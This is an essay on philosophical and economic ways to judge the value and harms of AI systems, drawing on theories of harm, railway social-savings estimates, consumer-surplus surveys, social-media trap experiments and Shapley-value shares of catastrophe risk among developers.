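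For some kinds of thing, being a good one means benefiting people. A good fire brigade saves people from fires, and if "a good AI system" meant one that leaves people better off, being good in that sense would matter a great deal. But "better off" means better off than they would otherwise have been, so this standard depends on a comparison with the system's absence. Judging something as good of its kind avoids that comparison only when the judgment concerns what the thing does, such as how well a knife cuts, rather than the difference it makes. Such a judgment may still involve comparison with rivals. The best programming model of 2023 would be a poor one now, although it works exactly as it did then.

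### Value in isolation

G. E. Moore, the most famous defender of the view that Geach and Thomson attack, held that goodness is a single property that all good things have in common. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he proposed detecting it by imagining a thing existing alone, without its usual causes or effects, and asking whether its existence would still be good. He imagined one world as beautiful as possible and another that was a heap of filth, with nobody ever able to see either. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist.

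The test deliberately removes all effects, so it is a strange way to judge a tool. A hammer alone in an empty universe would have nothing to hit. A file of model weights would be even more useless, with no computer to run it. Moore would have concluded that a hammer's value lies in its effects, not that hammers are worthless.

States of affairs suit the test much better. A child's recovery or a mathematician's understanding of a theorem still seems good when we ignore its consequences. Thomson doubts even this. In her example, Alfred shoots at Bertha and misses. Bertha's survival looks good until we learn that she was villainously trying to kill Alfred and now succeeds. Moore's supporters can reasonably reply that her survival was good in itself but had a dreadful effect. They then concede, however, that something's value in itself may be a poor guide to whether we should be glad it happened.

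Someone could apply the test to AI by treating a whole year of human life, models included, as one state of affairs. The test might show that the year was good, but to find out how much of its value was due to a particular model, they would have to imagine the year without it. Valuing each part separately and adding up the results would not avoid this comparison, because Moore himself held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts.

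Moore's isolation test may also remove what gives an object its value. A widow does not keep her wedding ring as a means to anything, yet in an empty universe the ring would be just a band of metal. Moore could reply that the value belongs to a larger whole, made up of the ring, the marriage and her memory of it. This reply saves the test but makes it even less applicable to single objects, and so to AI models. The one important exception would be a model with experiences of its own.

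### Judging things other than acts

Some critics of verdicts on whole systems think that only acts can be morally assessed, which would let us judge a company's decision to release a model but not the model itself. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued against such restrictions. *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (Kagan 1992) introduced the term "evaluative focal point" for the kind of thing that a moral theory assesses. Act consequentialists judge acts by their results. Rule consequentialists judge rules by their results, and then judge acts by whether they conform to the best rules. Other theories start from motives, institutions or character traits. Kagan observed that a theory can assess all of these directly instead of choosing one.

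Kagan defended this direct approach in *Evaluative Focal Points* (2000) and applied it to everything, including atoms, the weather, sewer systems and suns. If a sewer system can be judged this way, a language model presumably can be too.

Part of Kagan's case concerns people who assess only acts directly and rate rules by the right acts they produce. They cannot simply count right acts, because one disastrous act can far outweigh a few mildly harmful ones. They must therefore weigh each act by how much good it does, and Kagan thought this amounted to abandoning their view. *What Global Consequentialism Isn't* (2009) calls that inference an error. Their view still seems to differ from one that judges rules directly. A rule might do good without changing anybody's acts, perhaps by reassuring people, and only someone who judges rules directly would credit it for that.

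Even if Kagan is right, his verdicts still involve comparison. He remarked that rules have results only when people teach, accept, mock or flout them. Ord (2008) generalises the point in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*. Before we can ask which climate is best, we have to say where and when, such as Oxford in the eighteenth century or Madagascar throughout its existence. Ord calls this the role. On his definition, x is better than y in a role if the outcome with x in that role would be better than the outcome with y in it. The same weights could be the best available in the role of a tool for vetted security teams and among the worst as a free public chatbot.

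Ord shows that the formula gives absurd results when x and y are not real alternatives. Suppose he did not scratch his finger this morning. The world in which the Holocaust happens is the actual one. The world in which he scratches his finger contains both the Holocaust and a scratch, so it is slightly worse, and the formula implies that the scratch is worse than the Holocaust. Ord's remedy is to compare two things only if each would be absent if the other were present. Two AI models that would both have existed anyway do not meet this condition, so asking which of them makes the world better could produce similarly absurd results.

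The best candidate for a role may still be worse than no candidate. If Maxwell were going to kill somebody, Helen might be the person whose death would do the least damage, but this does not mean that he ought to kill her. Ord therefore adds the condition that something ought to fill a role only if leaving the role empty would not be better. To justify putting a model in control of a power grid, someone would have to show both that it is the safest model available and that it is no worse than having no model in control, which is a comparison with absence.

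Other philosophers doubt that much is gained by assessing things other than acts. McElwee, in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, questions whether consequentialism is as plausible for motives, institutions or climates as it is for acts. Thornley, in *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, discusses Sarah, a doctor who kills a healthy person to save five patients with the organs. Even if the act has the best results, something seems deeply wrong with Sarah, and those who assess motives directly can say that she has the wrong ones. Thornley replies that people who assess only acts can capture this too, because her act is evidence of extraordinarily ruthless motives, and therefore evidence that she has acted wrongly in the past and will again. Similarly, calling a model bad may often be a remark about the decisions its developer has made and is likely to make.

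On the other side, Pettit refers in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited* to his earlier argument that it is hard to avoid judging institutions by their consequences. In *Global consequentialism*, Greaves (2020) defends a version of Kagan's approach but finds it unclear whether this approach improves on ranking everything as better or worse. For AI systems, a ranking is probably enough. We can say that one sewer system is better than another, or than open ditches, without claiming that any of them acted wrongly.

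### Harm without a comparison

The leading theory of harm is comparative, although harm looks like a more promising basis for a non-comparative verdict because a broken leg seems bad whatever would have happened instead. *Harm* (Hanna 2015) formulates this theory, the counterfactual comparative account, as the view that an event is overall harmful for someone if it leaves them worse off than they are in the closest possible world where it does not occur.

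This account faces all the difficulties about closest worlds. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes involve chance, the usual approach to counterfactuals leaves the value of any event for a person indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They think the only way to avoid this result is to adopt a theory that lets us ignore atypical possibilities. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a paper by Adam Wingårdh, who argues that the problem affects most standard cases of harm, so that it is neither true nor untrue that the victim would otherwise have been better off.

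An older objection applies even when we know exactly what would have happened. *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, by Johansson and Risberg, describes a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he had not sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. Batman is better off than he would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual account the Joker has not harmed him. This is the preemption problem. By the same reasoning, an AI company whose chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice could deny doing any harm on the grounds that it would otherwise have released an even worse chatbot.

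Some defenders accept the surprising result and compare the Joker to a police officer who finds your parking meter expired and feeds it with coins from your own unlocked car, which saves you a fine. Saying that the officer harmed you does sound odd. But the comparison is convincing only if the officer, unlike the Joker, could not have just walked away.

Daniel Immerman has proposed comparing what an agent does with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg object that this comparison fails when an agent does several things at once, as a company always does. According to *Some Acts Really Harm*, which criticises him, Alastair Norcross thinks that strictly speaking no act harms anyone, and that whether the word "harm" fits depends on the context.

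Gardner (2014) defines non-comparative theories as holding that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be in a bad state, where the badness does not depend on a comparison with another state she would or could have been in. On such a theory, the Joker harms Batman because a streaming, burning eye is bad to have.

Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, counts pain, early death, bodily damage and deformity as clear cases of harm. Harman therefore accepts that a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix harms the patient by cutting a hole in her abdomen. The cut is a reason not to operate, but the surgeon has a stronger reason to go ahead, because the patient would otherwise suffer worse pain and die. On this view, someone can act rightly and leave you much better off while still harming you.

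But greater benefits do not always excuse a harm. Seana Shiffrin's 1999 article on wrongful life describes a rich man who flies over a neighbouring island and, with no other way to share his fortune, drops cubes of gold worth millions on its inhabitants. One cube breaks a man's arm. The man may end up glad it happened, but Shiffrin thinks the donor has harmed him and owes him at least an apology. She argues that we may break an unconscious person's arm to save their life but not to make them rich. If she is right, a developer cannot justify injuring some users without their consent just by showing that the same users also gained a lot.

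Harman developed her account for harms to people who would not otherwise exist. She imagines a lax policy on radioactive waste that changes industry and everyday routines, and so changes who meets and has children with whom. Decades later, the waste gives cancer to people who would never have been born without the policy. They are no worse off than they would have been otherwise, but Harman thinks the policy harms them. An AI system with a billion users must also change who meets whom. So on the counterfactual account, even a system that poisoned the water could harm almost no one born long after its release.

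Theories based on bad states have their own counterexamples. Johansson and Risberg point out that painless killing usually puts the victim in no intrinsically bad state, so one version of the theory implies that it is harmless. Harman avoids this by measuring people against a fixed norm, a healthy body and a normal lifespan, so that dying early always counts as harm. This is still a comparison, but with a norm rather than with what would otherwise have happened. The approach works well for bodies but would work less well for many of the harms people attribute to AI, because nobody knows what a normal, healthy amount of privacy or of trust in what one reads would be.

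Another version compares the victim's condition with how things were before. Johansson and Risberg imagine a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother secretly gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than he was before the drug, yet she has obviously harmed him. People debating AI may be tempted to use before-and-after figures instead of comparisons with imagined worlds, but those figures can miss harm in the same way. A lonely teenager who was starting to make friends but now spends every evening with a chatbot may be no lonelier than last year and still have lost a great deal.

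Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines the approaches, so that a person suffers harm if they are worse off or badly off. Johansson and Risberg instead say that an event harms someone when it adversely affects their well-being, and they leave "adversely affects" undefined. Their account fits all the examples by relying on our existing understanding of what affects people badly, but we often lack that understanding in the disputed AI cases.

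### What a list of harms and benefits can show

A critic with a non-comparative account of harm could list all the harms and benefits that an AI system causes. Even if every item were accurate, the total could mislead, and airbags show one reason why. The critic would count the broken noses and occasional deaths that airbags cause as harms. But a driver who climbs out of a wrecked car unhurt is in ordinary health. The airbag benefited her by preventing her death, and the critic can't count that without asking what would have happened without the airbag. A strictly non-comparative list therefore underrates anything whose main benefit is protection, such as a model that finds security holes before attackers do.

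Suppose we include prevented harms in the ledger and somehow get every entry right. In a hypothetical year, 400 patients get a correct diagnosis from a chatbot, and 50 people lose their savings to fraudsters who used it to write convincing letters. If, without the chatbot, 395 of the patients would have got the same diagnosis just as soon from another service, while the fraudsters would have found no substitute, then the chatbot's existence made a difference of 5 diagnoses and 50 frauds. If instead nobody else would have diagnosed the patients, but other software would have helped the fraudsters in 48 of the 50 cases, the difference is 400 diagnoses and 2 frauds. The overall verdict would probably differ between these two cases, even though the ledger is the same.

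The world can therefore be better off with something that causes many harms, or worse off with something that causes far more benefits than harms. Adding up a system's benefits and harms gives the right overall answer if none of them would have happened without the system. Assuming this means choosing a baseline in which nothing else takes the system's place. Developers' estimates of absolute risk also leave out what others would have done.

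The ledger is still worth keeping for other purposes. It disproves a company's claim that its product is harmless. Each fraud victim still has a complaint, and perhaps a claim to compensation, despite the 400 diagnoses, just as the surgeon still has to justify the cut. A long run of similar entries also shows where changing the safeguards would help, whether the system is good or bad overall.

### Could existing be good for the model itself?

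The effects discussed so far are all on people. A model's own good would matter too if it had welfare, meaning that its life could go well or badly for it. Nobody has established whether any model does. Anyone judging the existence of a model with welfare would have to consider whether existing was better for it than never existing, a question philosophers have long discussed about human beings.

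In Appendix G of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered the objection that we benefit someone only by making them better off than they would otherwise have been, and that people who never exist are not badly off. He was willing to grant that causing someone to exist cannot be *better* for them, since the alternative would not have been worse for them, but he thought it could still be *good* for them. When we say it was good for a woman that her parents conceived her, we do not imply that it would have been bad for her if they hadn't. This judgment is non-comparative, and it may be the most natural one in the debate, since someone with a rich and happy life can surely call it good without imagining never having existed.

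John Broome argued that it cannot be better for a person to live than never to have lived. If it were better for her, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for.

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject Broome's first step. They treat "better for" as a relation between two states and a person, which can hold only if the person exists. Since the woman exists, her life can be better for her than never existing. Had she never existed, the relation would not have held, so her nonexistence would not have been worse for her. They suggest imagining a guardian angel who wants only what is good for her. If the angel ought to prefer that she exist, existing is better for her. They do not have to claim that someone who never exists has any welfare level, even zero.

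If a child would live for a week in agony, most people think that someone who cared about the child would prefer that it never exist, even though the alternative contains nothing for the child. Critics may wonder what the angel is comparing the person's life with, but it would be strange if a preference between existing and never existing made sense only for bad lives. *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating* (Bradley, 2012) also argues that bringing someone into existence can harm or benefit them.

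If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, this comparison with absence is easier than the others. Without the model, the world might contain a careless rival's product, or nothing similar for years. Which of these happens makes an enormous difference to everyone else but none to the model, because it has no welfare in either case. The exception is if the company trains the model but keeps it internal, because the model then exists.

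This does not mean that a developer has a reason to create happy models. Many people think there is a strong reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but no strong reason to create someone who would be happy. Bradley argues that this asymmetry conflicts with a plausible principle about irrelevant alternatives. Harman's position depends on what else the developer could do. In one of her examples, a fourteen-year-old has a baby and gives it a bad start in life, when she could have waited and given a different child a good one. Harman thinks the girl acts wrongly because, although having the baby now benefits it as well as harming it, waiting would have given another child similar benefits without the harm. On similar reasoning, a company that could train either a model that suffers or a different one that does not should train the second. In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman regards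 the choice of whether to create anyone at all as the hard case, because refraining benefits nobody.

Recent advice on creating AI systems that might have welfare is mostly cautious. In 2025 Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed that organisations should develop conscious AI only if doing so would contribute significantly to understanding such systems or preventing their mistreatment, and only with effective measures to minimise the risk of suffering. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in an essay that August that companies should not build systems that even seem conscious. Following either recommendation could mean never creating some models whose lives would have been good, and anyone who rejects the asymmetry, as Bradley does, has to count that against the recommendation.

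## Can the value of a whole technology be measured?

Economists usually leave the welfare of machines aside and ask what a technology is worth to people. They have put dollar figures on railways, chatbots and social media platforms. To get each figure, they had to assume what the world would be like without the technology, and their assumptions differed widely.

### Railways replaced by canals

Around 1960, many historians believed that the railway had made America rich. The economic historian Robert Fogel objected that the railway's wide use did not prove this. If trains had been only slightly cheaper than canal boats and otherwise no different, everyone would have switched to them, but the country would have gained almost nothing.

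Fogel proposed measuring the gain by the "social saving", the extra amount it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places in the same year without railways. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, writes this as a formula:

social saving = (price before − price after) × quantity after

If a million people buy something for $8 that would have cost them $10 without the innovation, the social saving is $2 million.

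Fogel estimated that railways saved about 1 per cent of national income in 1890 on transporting farm goods between regions, assuming that canals would otherwise have carried most of the goods. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income.

The saving on shorter journeys was harder to estimate, because some farms would not have existed without a railway nearby. Carting their crops to a distant canal could have cost many times what the crops were worth, but a railway can't be worth more to a farm than its harvest. Fogel therefore made a second estimate in which Americans adapted to having no railways. Using detailed maps, he found routes for 37 extra canals, 5,000 miles in all, that would have been worth digging. He also assumed that some roads would be improved and the worst-placed land would go out of use. Depending on which changes he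 included, the saving on these shorter journeys fell as low as 0.8 per cent of output.

In his 1964 book, Fogel concluded that even without such adaptation, the saving on all freight came to at most 4.7 per cent of America's gross national product in 1890. He did not count passengers.

The formula exaggerates the gain when a lower price leads people to buy more, and Leunig shows that the exaggeration grows with the fall in price. Suppose AI cuts the price of a translation from $50 to 50 cents, and people then order a million translations a year. The social saving is $49.5 million. But at $50 they might have ordered only 10,000, because few translations were worth that much to anyone. If demand rises in proportion as the price falls, the real gain to customers is about $2.3 million, less than a twentieth of the social saving. Valuing AI at what it would cost to hire people to write everything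 that chatbots now write would therefore greatly overstate its value.

Fogel later accepted this point and calculated that a similar allowance would cut his saving on farm goods by 28 per cent. An overestimate had suited his purpose anyway, since he wanted to show that America could have managed without railways. If even an inflated figure was below 5 per cent, the true one had to be smaller. That reasoning is sound only if the formula omits nothing large, and his critics thought it omitted something large.

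Some critics questioned Fogel's assumption that, without railroads, canals could have carried far more freight at the same cost per ton. The cost might have risen as boats queued to load, or fallen as heavier traffic paid for bigger boats. It is hard to say which, because by 1890 people had long stopped trying to improve canals. Anyone imagining the present without AI has the same difficulty, since the money and talent that went into AI would have improved something else.

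Other critics pointed to spillovers, meaning benefits to people who never paid for the transport. Paul David argued that cheap transport let other industries expand and lower their own costs, which could make the benefit ten times Fogel's estimate. David gave no examples, but Leunig supplies one. By 1897 the mail-order company Sears had a 786-page catalogue, and it could do business on that scale only because trains delivered more quickly and reliably than canal boats could have.

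Later economists have tried to include more of these effects. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) estimated how each county's access to markets elsewhere affected the value of its farmland. They calculated that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 64 per cent. New waterways would have prevented only 13 per cent of this loss, and better country roads 20 per cent, which suggests that adapting would have been harder than Fogel thought. The 64 per cent is a share of land value, so it isn't directly comparable with Fogel's figure, which is a share of a year's output. For manufacturing, Hornbeck and Rotemberg, in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, find much larger gains than earlier studies did once they account for labour and capital having been poorly allocated before.

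Even historians who agree on the method can disagree about the result. Albert Fishlow's estimate of the saving in 1890 was about twice Fogel's, and Leunig considers both men's assumptions legitimate. Still, Fogel's readers knew what he was comparing railways with and could dispute each canal he included. Mexico and Brazil had few canals, so trains there replaced wagons, which explains why estimates of the saving in those countries are around 20 to 40 per cent of national income.

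### What people would accept to go without

Economists can estimate how much people value a current technology by asking whether they would give it up for money. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, recruited American AI users online, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. They asked whether each participant would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one sum of money, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500.

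The smallest sum a person would take is their willingness to accept. For a service people already have, it measures consumer surplus, the benefit a customer gets beyond the price they pay. A single yes or no does not reveal anyone's exact figure, but the share of people who refuse at each price traces out a demand curve. If F(p) is the share who would accept p dollars, the median is the price at which F(p) equals one half. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, which the economists cut off at their highest offer:

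mean = ∫ [1 − F(p)] dp, from p = 0 to p = 500

In March 2026, the mean value per user was $124.50 a month and the median about $11, based on 1,908 usable responses. In July 2025, the mean had been $98 and the median about $3. Multiplying the March mean by twelve months and an estimated 115 million users gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that tracks the estimate, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026, 58 per cent more than a year earlier, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

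If every user had the median value, the March total would be only about $16 billion. Most of the $172 billion therefore comes from a minority who value the tools very highly, and their values are the hardest to measure. Twelve per cent of respondents refused even $500, so the cut-off probably makes the total too low. But nobody gave up AI or received any money, and people may answer differently when an offer is real.

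A deeper problem is the baseline, because each person imagined losing AI alone while colleagues, rivals and friends kept it. The $172 billion adds up about 115 million of these individual losses, and nobody in the survey was asked to imagine a world without AI. For example, an illustrator might need $300 a month to give up AI because her competitors use it to work faster. If nobody had it, she might be just as well off, or better off. Her $300 still counts as a benefit, although some of it would only compensate her for falling behind her competitors.

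Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is not a full account of welfare. They leave out AI companies' profits, addiction, gains and losses of expertise, and any change in the pace of scientific discovery. They also exclude people who had never used generative AI. If a fraudster used a chatbot to steal the savings of a pensioner who had never used one, her loss would not affect the total. A developer that cited the $172 billion when weighing the benefits and risks of its models would have to count losses like hers separately.

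### Leaving alone or leaving together

To find out how a product affects people who don't use it, economists can vary the conditions under which they ask users to give it up. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to quit TikTok or Instagram on their own, and then how much they would want if everyone quit together.

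The two offers can produce opposite results. Let u(1, X) be a student's well-being if she uses a free platform that a share X of other people use, and u(0, X) her well-being if she stays off it while they use it. The usual consumer surplus, u(1, X) − u(0, X), compares using the platform with being left out. The platform's existence is worth u(1, X) − u(0, 0) to her, where u(0, 0) is her well-being if nobody uses it.

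Suppose a product is worth $0 to a user when nobody uses it, u(0, 0), −$20 when she and others use it, u(1, X), and −$60 when others use it and she doesn't, u(0, X). She would need $40 to leave by herself, but she would pay $20 for everyone to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. She can be caught in it without being addicted or confused, because being left out is worse for her than taking part and she can't make the others leave.

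In the experiments, in the summer of 2023, economists first asked each user to choose between four more weeks on the platform and different amounts of money, until they had narrowed the user's price to a $20 range. A computer would then draw the actual payment, and a student selected for the study would get it only if it was above their price, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

For the collective offer, the economists told students that they would run a much larger study at any university where they could recruit two-thirds of the students. One participant, picked at random, might then choose whether all participants would leave the platform for four weeks. That student could ask to be paid for this or pay to make it happen, and the economists would pay the other students whatever they required. Users also put a price on an intermediate case, in which all other participants had been offered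 money to leave.

| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The user leaves after the others have received offers to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participants leave, including the user | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

About 90 per cent of users placed a positive value on the platforms when they imagined leaving alone. But 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users placed a negative value on their platform's existence. The average value for Instagram's existence was negative, but the median was $10, so a minority with strong feelings pulled the average below zero.

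Students who didn't use the platforms were even more eager to get rid of them. On average, they would have paid $65 to remove TikTok and $39 to remove Instagram, though only 25 people answered about Instagram. A standard calculation of consumer surplus would have put their losses at zero. When the economists made the same offers for navigation apps, they found that the apps' existence had a large positive value, so the students were probably not just expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies.

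The collective departure never took place, because the economists did not recruit enough students at any university. They concede that their instructions may have come close to deception. Students did take the idea fairly seriously. On average, they gave the Instagram departure about a 45 per cent chance, and those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platform's existence.

A bigger worry is that only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to join the study. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent of those who agreed said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39 per cent of those who refused. The experiment probably overstates how unhappy students in general are with Instagram, although 39 per cent is still a lot.

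*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33 per cent of TikTok users in the experiment said they would prefer a world without TikTok. So users resent Instagram more than TikTok by this measure, but the money offers give the opposite order. The evidence that some students are trapped is fairly strong, but estimates of how many depend a good deal on how you ask. Among users who wanted a platform gone, the most common reason for staying on it was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent gave for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok.

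In this baseline, participating students on one campus leave one platform for four weeks, while the rest of the world and the rival platforms continue as usual. The value of the rivals also depends on who leaves. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more when they considered a ban that would remove everyone from TikTok than when they considered leaving TikTok by themselves.

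### Is AI a trap too?

No published study seems to have made a paid collective offer for AI. The closest is probably *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025). In its main experiment, 993 American parents of teenagers said how much money they would give up to get their child a three-month premium AI subscription worth $60. One in every hundred participants would actually receive either the subscription or money.

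Parents gave separate answers for cases in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of teenagers in their state used AI. They were willing to pay $1.83 more for every ten percentage points of extra use by others. The amount rose by over 60 per cent between the lowest and highest cases.

The economists also had about half the parents read about a field experiment in which students with access to GPT later scored nearly 20 per cent worse on a test of quantitative reasoning without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, but were willing to pay about as much for it as the other parents. However, 57 per cent of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents.

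This looks a lot like the social media trap. Some parents said they let their child use AI so that the child wouldn't fall behind, although they would rather no student had it. But the question about a ban involved no money, so we can't tell from the answers how much parents would give up to get one, or how much the parents who opposed it would lose. The question also covered only students' use of AI, and a mother who wants her son to learn algebra without AI may be very glad that her doctor uses it.

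### A small chance of catastrophe

None of these methods would detect a small chance of catastrophe. Fogel used prices and quantities from a past year, and those figures don't reflect disasters that could have happened but didn't. Asking users how much money they would want in exchange for giving up their own access misses the danger for another reason. If one person gives up chatbots for a month, everyone else keeps using them, so a pandemic that starts with a misused model becomes no less likely. Even a user who was terrified of such a pandemic would therefore have no reason to ask for less money.

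A collective offer could in principle include the danger, because it can cover everybody. But if one campus went without AI for four weeks, the danger would barely change. Even if economists could make the offer to the whole world, people would still need to know the odds, and future generations could not reply.

The verdict could easily depend on the missing number, the probability of a disaster. Suppose AI brings a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that would cost Americans $200 trillion. The expected cost is $200 billion a year, more than the latest estimate of consumer surplus. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected cost is $20 billion a year, about a ninth of the surplus. The survey responses could be identical in both cases, so an economist who wants to subtract the expected loss from the surplus has to get the probability from somewhere else.

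### One model among close substitutes

All three methods suit a technology better than a single AI model, because a model usually has close substitutes. For example, in a 1978 study of steam power in Britain, which Leunig reviews, Nick von Tunzelmann put the social saving from all steam engines in 1800 at about 0.2 per cent of output. James Watt's improvements accounted for only about half of this, because without them factories could still have used cruder, earlier engines. Both figures are small partly because Britain had only 12,000 horsepower of Watt engines in 1800. Leunig expects that a later year would give a much higher value for steam.

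AI users seem to have plenty of substitutes. Respondents to the March 2026 survey used 2.6 AI products on average, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI tools. But the economists had asked about losing every AI tool at once, so their results do not measure the value of any single product.

Suppose a man would need $120 a month to give up all three of his chatbots, but only $5 to give up any one of them, since the other two would do nearly everything it did. The separate values add up to $15, but the three together are worth $120. Both figures are correct. The $105 difference depends on his having at least one chatbot, and his answers don't show how to divide it among the three companies.

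Making the offer collective would not help much. If everyone left one chatbot, most people would move to another and get similar benefits, and anyone who gave up AI entirely would face about the same pressure as before. TikTok suited the experiment better because people use it partly for the other users, who might not all move to the same rival.

A model that can do something no other model can is an exception. An economist could compare it with the previous generation, as von Tunzelmann did with Watt's engine, but the result would apply only until a competitor caught up.

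## How much risk counts against one system when others pose the same risk?

Someone with three similar chatbots would hardly miss one of them but might badly miss all three. Similarly, if several AI systems could each cause the same disaster, removing one may barely lower the chance of it, and every developer can truthfully say this about its own system.

In an online argument about marginal risk, one commenter offered a deliberately simple model. Each developer has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and only a 10 per cent chance of having learned to make it safe by then. Developers succeed or fail independently. The first to succeed decides what happens to everyone, because a safe AI would prevent later dangerous ones, and all those that succeed are equally likely to be first. The chance that at least one of n developers succeeds is 1 − 0.2ⁿ, so

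chance of catastrophe = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

The risk is 72 per cent with one developer, 86.4 per cent with two and 89.28 per cent with three. If any one of the three had never existed, the risk would be only 2.88 percentage points lower. If each developer is responsible only for its own marginal risk, the three together are responsible for 8.64 points, and no one is responsible for the remaining 80 or so.

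Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when several causes would each have been enough to produce it. In this model there is a nearly 90 per cent chance that at least two of the three developers build such an AI, so removing any one developer would usually still leave the world in danger.

Overdetermination matters much less when each risk is small. Suppose two virus laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance per month of starting a pandemic. Together they have a 1.99 per cent chance, and closing either one lowers that by 0.99 percentage points, almost its entire risk. The director of one laboratory would therefore be wrong, both mathematically and ethically, to excuse its risk by pointing to the other.

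Other people's recklessness makes your own contribution to the risk small only in special circumstances. The disaster may have been very likely anyway, as in the commenter's model. People may have a substitute, as the Anchor's regulars had the pub next door. Or the risks may have a common source. AI developers use similar methods, so an undiscovered flaw could be present in all their models or in none. In that extreme case, if three models each have a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is also 1 per cent, and removing one model would not reduce it.

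The commenter's calculation also leaves out how developers affect each other. Suppose a third competitor makes everyone hurry, and the chance of making the AI safe falls from 10 to 5 per cent. The risk with three developers is then 94.24 per cent, so the third adds 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88.

### Sharing out the total

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. If the developers arrive one at a time and each is assigned the risk it adds, the first gets 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88. A developer's Shapley value is the average of what it is assigned over every possible order of arrival. Three developers can arrive in six orders, and each comes first, second and last in two of them. Each one's Shapley value is therefore (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3, or 29.76 points, and the three values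 add up to the full 89.28.

In general, let v(S) be the risk when only the developers in group S exist, and let n be the number of developers. Developer i's share is

Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of developers in it. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley proved that no other method meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets zero, and a member's share of two combined problems is the sum of its shares of each.

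Counting 29.76 points of risk against a developer seems much fairer than counting 2.88. But a developer can't remove 29.76 points by stopping, and the gap between the risk counted against it and the risk it could remove becomes serious when developers are unequal. Suppose one of the three is more careful than the others and has a 50 per cent chance of making its AI safe.

| Developer | Risk if it were the only one | Change in risk because it exists alongside the other two | Shapley value |
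|---|---|---|---|
| First careless developer | 72% | +8.9 points | 33.9 points |
| Second careless developer | 72% | +8.9 points | 33.9 points |
| Careful developer | 40% | −10.3 points | 8.3 points |

With all three developers, the chance of catastrophe is about 76 per cent. Without the careful one it would be 86.4 per cent, because a careless developer would be more likely to come first. The careful developer's Shapley share of the risk is still 8.3 percentage points, mainly because of the orderings in which it is added first and endangers a world that was safe until then. A board that treated this share as the harm it could prevent would close the company and make everyone less safe. In this model, the third developer's presence lowers the risk only if its chance of making the AI safe exceeds about 19 per cent, so a company can't rely on this argument merely because it thinks itself a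 little better than its rivals.

Derek Parfit raised the general objection in an earlier chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can lift them out. You could be one of the four, but if you go elsewhere, you can save ten other people on your own, and a fifth person will take your place on the platform. If the four rescuers share the credit equally, your share is 25 lives. If you try to maximise your share, you will stand on the platform and the ten will die, even though the miners would have been saved without you. The Shapley method, applied to all five potential rescuers, would credit you with 20 lives, which is still more than ten and so just as misleading. Shares can help a court divide compensation, but someone deciding whether to act needs to compare what will happen if they do with what will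 happen if they don't.

### Harm that people do together

Parfit argued that an act can be wrong, even if it harms no one by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off, since he would have died anyway. If only the difference each act made counted, nobody would have harmed him, and Parfit rejected that conclusion.

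This needs a rule about who belongs to the group. The man would have lived if the two killers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore picked out the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the commenter's model, if any two developers stopped, the last one would still pose a 72 per cent risk. The smallest group that can remove the danger is all three developers, so each of them belongs to it, but a company that only forecasts the weather does not.

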